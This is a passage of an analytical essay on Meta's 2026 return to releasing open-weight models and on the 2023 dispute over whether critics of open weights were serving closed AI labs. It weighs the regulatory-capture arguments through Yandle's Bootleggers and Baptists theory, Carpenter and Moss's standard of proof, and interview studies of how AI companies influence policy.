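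The same terms cover the model's output, so it is unclear whether developers can safely use that output to train other models. This is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's essay, in which he defends the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe" and warns against restricting companies that train their models on the output of others. Meta had made the same exception for itself in 2023. Lambert expects many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

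### Who publishes the leading open-weight models

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. An AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026), names Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM as the models that people have considered the frontrunners. Wang called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model to date, and Lambert agrees that it leads the other American ones "by quite some margin". But he places it behind Kimi K3, from July, and GLM-5.3, from August, and about level with a smaller model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He counts more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that are better than any Western one except Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the American start-up Reflection.

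Lambert estimates that the October releases roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. He has also found that Western models attract far more users than Chinese models of the same size and quality. The French company Mistral announced a trillion-parameter model in the same week.

The public could still download strong models after Meta stopped publishing its leading ones, which supports Christopher Manning's view in June 2023 that language models would spread without Meta. It is harder to say whether this would have happened without the first LLaMA. Still, a rule that bound only American developers would have achieved less by 2026 than the critics hoped, and an international rule would have needed China's agreement.

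### Why Meta changed its policy

Meta's stated reason is partly safety. Zuckerberg mentioned new safety concerns in 2025, the company planned a safety review before opening any of its new models, and Wang gave security as a reason for keeping the best ones closed. The pattern of releases also fits this explanation. Muse Spark Open was weaker than models anyone could already download, so publishing it probably added little risk, whereas Muse Wonder might have added more. But Zuckerberg spent most of his 2026 essay arguing that people exaggerate the dangers of spreading AI widely, which Meta would be unlikely to publish if its main motive were fear of misuse.

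Competition explains the same pattern at least as well. In the essay, Zuckerberg calls AI "likely the most competitive industry in history" and says that rivals copy innovations within months and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". A company that believes this has good reason to keep its best model private and publish one that its rivals have already overtaken. Meta's competitive position had also changed. It had struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as ABC News noted, but in September 2026 Wang described its new Muse Spark 1.3 as competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Meta had not decided whether to publish that model either, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

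Meta also had more to lose by giving models away than in 2023. By late 2026 it had its own API and planned to charge for heavier use of its AI products, so a free copy of Muse Wonder would have competed with something Meta was selling. Cost may also have driven the decision. The deal that brought in Wang was worth nearly $15 billion, and Zuckerberg expects to build enormous amounts of computing capacity. The evidence for this motive is only circumstantial, but the new licence requires companies to negotiate once their earnings pass a limit, which suggests that Meta wants some of the money back.

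The change of leadership fits the timing best. According to Nover, Yann LeCun had proposed openness, and a new division under Wang produced the closed models. Zuckerberg linked the return to open releases to the division now being "up and running", but logistics can't fully explain the pause, because the division had finished Muse Spark in April and chose not to publish it. Wang expects open models to dominate the field and wants the centre of their development to stay in the United States, according to Kitson, so he wasn't simply opposed to openness. Zuckerberg was also in charge throughout and approved both policies.

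European law may explain a little of why Meta released Muse Spark Open, but not why it kept its other models closed. The EU's AI Act spares open-source models some of its documentation requirements, and Kitson suggests that Muse Spark Open qualifies. But the exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, and a licence with revenue limits and forbidden uses is hard to describe as open source. The exemption would therefore be a poor reason to publish this model.

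Meta's current policy resembles some of what its critics asked for in 2023. It tests models against written criteria, someone other than the chief executive reviews the releases, and the strongest models stay on computers that Meta controls. The critics may have helped to make such precautions normal across the industry, which would be hard to detect in any one company's decisions. But Meta has not publicly credited them, and the timing makes it less likely that their pressure caused the change. Meta published more powerful weights in July 2023, July 2024 and April 2025, and it changed course only after it had hired new leaders and decided to compete directly with the closed labs.

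## How critics and defenders argued about capture

People argued about whose interests Meta's 2023 critics served, whether or not those critics influenced the company. Much of that argument used a theory that the economist Bruce Yandle published in 1983.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a US government body, to review rules that other agencies had proposed. He assumed that regulators chose expensive rules by mistake and expected to teach them some economics, but many already knew a good deal of it. He was even more surprised that companies did not always oppose costly rules, and that some feared he would get rid of them.

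Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, explained this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they shut down the legal competition for a day. The two groups do not have to cooperate. Yandle thought such alliances did best when the public was worried about something and the solution also moved money from one group to another. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, he called the idea a "perhaps novel but crude theory".

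Marc Andreessen applied the theory to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He is a venture capitalist whose firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in technology companies, and he was on Meta's board. The essay came out on 6 June, the day the senators sent their letter to Meta. The timing seems to have been a coincidence, since he was writing about AI regulation in general.

In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source competitors. He argued that the bootleggers usually win, "even when the Baptists are right". His example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformers hoped would break up the banks that were "too big to fail". He wrote that the banks co-opted the law and were now much larger.

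So far, the capture charge is about effects, and is consistent with people like Holly Elmore being sincere. But Andreessen also wrote that anyone who received a salary or grants to "foster AI panic" was "probably a Bootlegger". He included activist groups, linking those words to what appears to be a podcast by the Center for Humane Technology, Tristan Harris's organisation. This stretches the term too far, because a bootlegger profits from the rule itself. Harris and Elmore made a living by arguing for restrictions, but neither would have shared in the profits of an AI cartel.

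Arguments that people's pay makes their motives suspect also apply to Andreessen, whose investments and seat on Meta's board gave him reasons to oppose regulation. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), question the sincerity of corporate accusations of capture that "seem to serve their own interests", and cite him as an example. These interests do not prove him wrong, and he conceded that it was not enough to attack people's motives without considering their arguments.

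If the sincere safety advocates (the "Baptists") are right about the danger, the obvious remedy is a rule that closed labs cannot exploit. The senators sought something like this when they proposed letting people sue AI companies directly.

The comparison with bootleggers is also imperfect, because bootleggers profit from a closing law by breaking it, while OpenAI would have to obey a licensing law. A closer parallel in Yandle's article is the London weavers, who in the thirteenth century obtained a clause in Magna Carta requiring all cloth woven in the realm to match the London standard. A company that already tests its models and publishes the results would be in a similar position if Congress required every developer to do the same. The senators had held up OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 as an example to Meta.

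### Who gains from licensing

The main dispute about effects was over the licensing framework that Blumenthal and Hawley published in September 2023. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, attended the Senate forum where Harris and Zuckerberg clashed. A month later she told Politico that only "a subset of companies" could cope with licensing, and that it would entrench existing monopolies. Politico's investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, also quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. He thought that any limit on who could work on "risky" AI would favour the companies already in the lead.

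Both wanted Congress to regulate the harms of existing systems, such as bias and the loss of privacy, whereas Andreessen thought that people were panicking. Their objection is harder to dismiss as a defence of Meta's business than his.

Mike Levine, the spokesman for Open Philanthropy, argued instead that rules for the most advanced models would burden companies with "vast resources", such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He said start-ups and independent researchers would gain an advantage because they built less dangerous systems and so would not need to comply.

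Both arguments can be correct because they describe different rules. If a licence cost each holder $10 million a year in audits and paperwork, that would be 1% of revenue for a company that earns $1 billion, but half for a start-up that earns $20 million. Raji would be right if every developer needed a licence. If the law exempted the start-up because its models were weak, the cost would fall on the large companies, as Levine said, at least until the start-up built something stronger. The senators did not settle in their outline which developers would need a licence.

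Neither argument fits Meta well, because it could have afforded a licence but would have had trouble controlling the models it published. Levine's start-ups could also have lost out, even if they didn't need licences themselves. A small company can build on Llama without training a comparable model. If licensing had stopped Meta from publishing the next version, that company would have had to pay a closed lab for access or use a weaker model.

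Wei and colleagues interviewed an economist who thought that regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when training runs cost a billion dollars, presumably because few newcomers could afford one anyway. But a free model lets a newcomer skip that cost, so a rule against publishing weights could still reduce competition.

The closed labs disagreed about licensing. Altman recommended it to the Senate in May 2023. A month later, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark tweeted that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". His opposition weakens the claim that licensing was a joint project of the closed labs. But the tweet committed Anthropic to little, and the safety tests that its chief executive recommended to the Senate in July could restrict open weights even without licensing.

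Atkinson answers the effect version of the capture argument much as Meredith Whittaker does, arguing that open models have not disrupted the small group of companies that dominate AI. That could be true even if Meta put financial pressure on its competitors, as TIME reported, because free models may force the leading companies to cut their prices without displacing them. A closed lab would still benefit from avoiding those cuts.

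### Open Philanthropy's network

Politico focused mainly on capture through a funding network. It reported that Open Philanthropy was funding congressional fellows and research at influential think tanks. Critics feared that this network would draw lawmakers' attention to distant catastrophes and away from rules that would immediately constrain the leading companies. Venkatasubramanian worried that Congress would get "one shot" at AI before it stopped paying attention.

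That fear does not fit the senators or the protesters very well, since both complained to Meta about present harms such as fraud and pornography. It better fits the Centre for the Governance of AI, which was most concerned about future models.

Politico's most striking evidence was an email of 19 April 2023 from Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the think tank RAND. Alstott attached a detailed proposal for licensing that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep the proposal off the public internet. RAND said this was because it was unfinished. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million that month to study the risks of advanced AI. In September, RAND's chief executive joined a trust that helps govern Anthropic.

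Alstott sent the email almost a month before Altman called for licensing at the Senate hearing, so Altman was not the only source of the idea in Congress. This supports the network version of the capture argument more than the direction version, because the proposal came from a think tank with a shared funder and there is no evidence that a lab asked for it. Politico does not report whether anyone in Blumenthal's or Hawley's office received the email. RAND denied that Open Philanthropy's money had affected its recommendations.

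Published research also linked the Centre to closed labs. The Centre's paper on open release listed no authors from those labs, but in July 2023 its researcher Markus Anderljung led *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a proposal for regulating the most advanced models. Its authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as people from universities, think tanks and a law firm. Co-authors can influence one another, but the labs' staff took part openly, and a regulator would want some advice from people who build the models.

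The best reply to the network version is that a shared fear of AI could explain both the friendships and the policies. Dustin Moskovitz told Politico that he invested in Anthropic for the same reason he gave money away, to make AI safer, and promised to put any returns into his philanthropic work. If he keeps that promise, Anthropic's success will not make him richer, though it will give his foundation more to spend. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow from OpenAI was working on licensing. A spokesperson said that the senator made "his own, independent decisions" and put consumers ahead of industry.

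### Elmore's charge against the labs

Elmore also accused closed labs of capture, but she thought they had captured the AI safety community. She told The Inside View that about ten years before ChatGPT's success made the subject respectable, people who worried about AI believed politicians would think they were crazy. They decided to solve the problem technically and to influence the companies building the technology, and some took jobs there. Elmore accepted that this had seemed sensible at the time, since it was presumably good for a lab to have a safety team.

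In her view, the labs then got these people "on team OpenAI". They became less willing to criticise their employers in public, and they came to believe that the way to make AI safe was to build a more capable model and test it. She called this "just a form of development" and found it suspiciously convenient for the companies. She admitted she was not an expert on the research.

Elmore's interviewer replied that safety research had made much more progress once researchers had language models to study. This is a good reason to work close to the most capable systems, even if it is also a convenient one to believe. Elmore doubted that the progress had been nearly enough. She thought researchers had neglected approaches that did not require more powerful models, and that these might do well with proper funding.

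Elmore's account of how companies escape regulation is compatible with Andreessen's account of how they obtain it. Someone who had absorbed the labs' outlook might find Meta a comfortable target, because attacking it would not upset friends at OpenAI or Anthropic. To that extent, Elmore's charge supports the network version. But it also implies that such a person would avoid protesting at OpenAI, where Elmore led her next campaign against a company.

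### Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof

These arguments mostly concern motives, connections and likely benefits. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the Harvard professors Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that none of these is enough to show capture. They think people diagnose capture far too readily, and they ask anyone who alleges it to establish three things.

The first is an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could disprove. Without one, "capture" may just mean a policy the speaker dislikes. Such an account is difficult to give for open weights, because people disagree about whether spreading powerful AI is more dangerous than concentrating it in a few companies. The senators' letter mentioned both dangers. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one can look for the public interest in the laws Congress has passed. But in 2023 Congress had passed no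 law on whether companies could publish model weights, so this would not have helped much.

The accuser must then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's. Congress never enacted the senators' framework, so anyone alleging capture could show at most an attempt. The industry was also divided, since Meta and OpenAI wanted different things. Carpenter and Moss argue that companies can capture policy either by obtaining rules or by weakening them, and they call the second kind corrosive capture. If strict rules on open weights would serve the public, Meta's lobbying against them could count as corrosive capture.

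Last, Carpenter and Moss require evidence that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. They insist on this because almost every rule makes somebody better off, and they quote the novelist P. D. James: "Every death was a suspicious death if one looked only at motive." A company may benefit from a rule by coincidence, or because a rule that serves the public also happens to suit the company.

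They apply the same standard to revealing documents. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, predicting that the commission it created would come to see things the railroads' way. Scholars repeatedly cited this letter as proof that the railroads had captured the commission, but it shows only what one interested observer expected. Similarly, OpenAI's chief scientist admitted that competition mattered more than safety in the decision to keep GPT-4's details secret. His admission is evidence of a motive at OpenAI, but not of anything OpenAI did to influence Meta's critics.

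Officials can also come to think like the companies they regulate, which is called cultural capture. Carpenter and Moss count this as capture only if the companies deliberately shaped the officials' ideas for their own benefit and the public suffered. The effect version fails their test because it makes no claim about intent. It can still be a good objection to a rule, even though "capture" is the wrong name for it.

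Carpenter and Moss admit that such a demanding test will miss some real cases. Even their best example, the airline industry's influence over the board that once controlled which companies could fly, lacks full proof of intent and action. They also allow that activists can capture regulation if they value safety more than the public does and skew the rules to match. Nobody in this dispute prominently made that accusation, though it could have been made against Elmore or the Centre for the Governance of AI without involving OpenAI.

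Finally, they distinguish between strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than without the regulation, and weak capture, which reduces the regulation's benefits but does not eliminate them. If a licensing law prevented serious harm but also gave closed labs some undeserved protection, Congress would have a reason to improve the law. It would not have to abandon the law, though people who quote Andreessen's argument tend to assume it would.

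### How AI companies influence policy

Industry influence rarely leaves the kind of evidence that Carpenter and Moss want. To learn how it works, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities and civil society, and most were in the United States. None then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI models.

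The experts most often mentioned agenda-setting, which came up in 15 interviews. Companies do this by shaping which problems officials worry about and which solutions seem reasonable. They may, for example, publish voluntary safety policies that lawmakers then treat as a starting point. Thirteen interviews covered advocacy, meaning lobbying, private meetings and social events. Wei and colleagues also cite research that found industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023.

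Academic capture came up in ten interviews. Companies can influence research by funding it or by lending computing power that universities cannot afford, and several experts saw a similar risk at think tanks. Nine interviews covered information management, or the selective release of facts. One expert cited OpenAI's decision to disclose so little about GPT-4. Seven interviews covered status, such as politicians' wish to associate with a "cool tech CEO", and seven covered influence over the media.

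OpenAI had access to several of these channels in 2023, when Altman discussed regulation privately with many lawmakers. Other companies used them too. Experts described arguments against regulating open-source models as a form of agenda-setting. They also mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded Mistral, which publishes open-weight models, and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the EU's AI Act.

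In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour more widely. They studied news coverage of large AI events and identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. *Law Proofing the Future* adds that AI is especially prone to capture because it changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few companies control most of the resources.

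Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. A majority worried more that industry would obtain weak rules, or none, than that it would use strict rules to keep out competitors. Only three interviews discussed using AI policy to affect competition. This is some evidence that the capture charge against Meta's critics concerns the less common danger.

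The evidence is limited because the sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before the United States had any general AI law for companies to exploit. Wei was a fellow at RAND, which paid for the study with gifts from its supporters and had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. Anyone who accepts the network version would expect a RAND study to play down the danger of strict rules. The experts came from a range of organisations, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

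### Evidence that could decide between the versions

Confirming the claim that labs directed Meta's critics would require a document or a credible witness showing that a lab sent a critic money, requests or drafts before the critic took up the subject. A record of a meeting would not be enough, since Altman had many reasons to talk to Congress.

The claim that AI labs directed their critics would be difficult to refute completely, because Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act and outsiders cannot demand the senators' correspondence. But it becomes less likely whenever a critic does something a lab would want to prevent, such as picketing its office or campaigning for a law to stop its next model.

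A researcher could test the network version by comparing people who had financial or personal ties to closed labs with similar people who had none. The network version would gain support if those with ties opposed open weights more often and treated the labs more gently, especially if their views had changed after a grant or a new job. If people without ties reached the same conclusions just as often, the network would explain little.

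Individual examples are less useful. Richard Ngo of OpenAI defended the existing Llama models, and Yoshua Bengio, who represented no lab, opposed further releases. Both cases count against the network version, but a critic could find others that support it. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because people who already feared AI sought out the same employers and funders. To prove capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, a researcher would also have to show that the labs cultivated these ties to change policy.

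The effect version of the capture argument would need evidence that open models reduce the closed labs' income, such as API prices falling faster after someone publishes a comparable model. Meta unintentionally created a rough test by releasing no leading open-weight model for well over a year after April 2025. If that had helped the closed labs, they should have found it easier to keep their prices up. But Chinese companies kept publishing strong models throughout, so it would be hard to isolate the effect of Meta's absence.

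The researcher would then have to weigh any gain against the audits, delays and lawsuits that the closed labs faced under the rule. The answer could differ between proposals. A licence that OpenAI could obtain easily and Meta could not would probably have helped OpenAI, but the indefinite pause that Elmore wanted would have hurt it.
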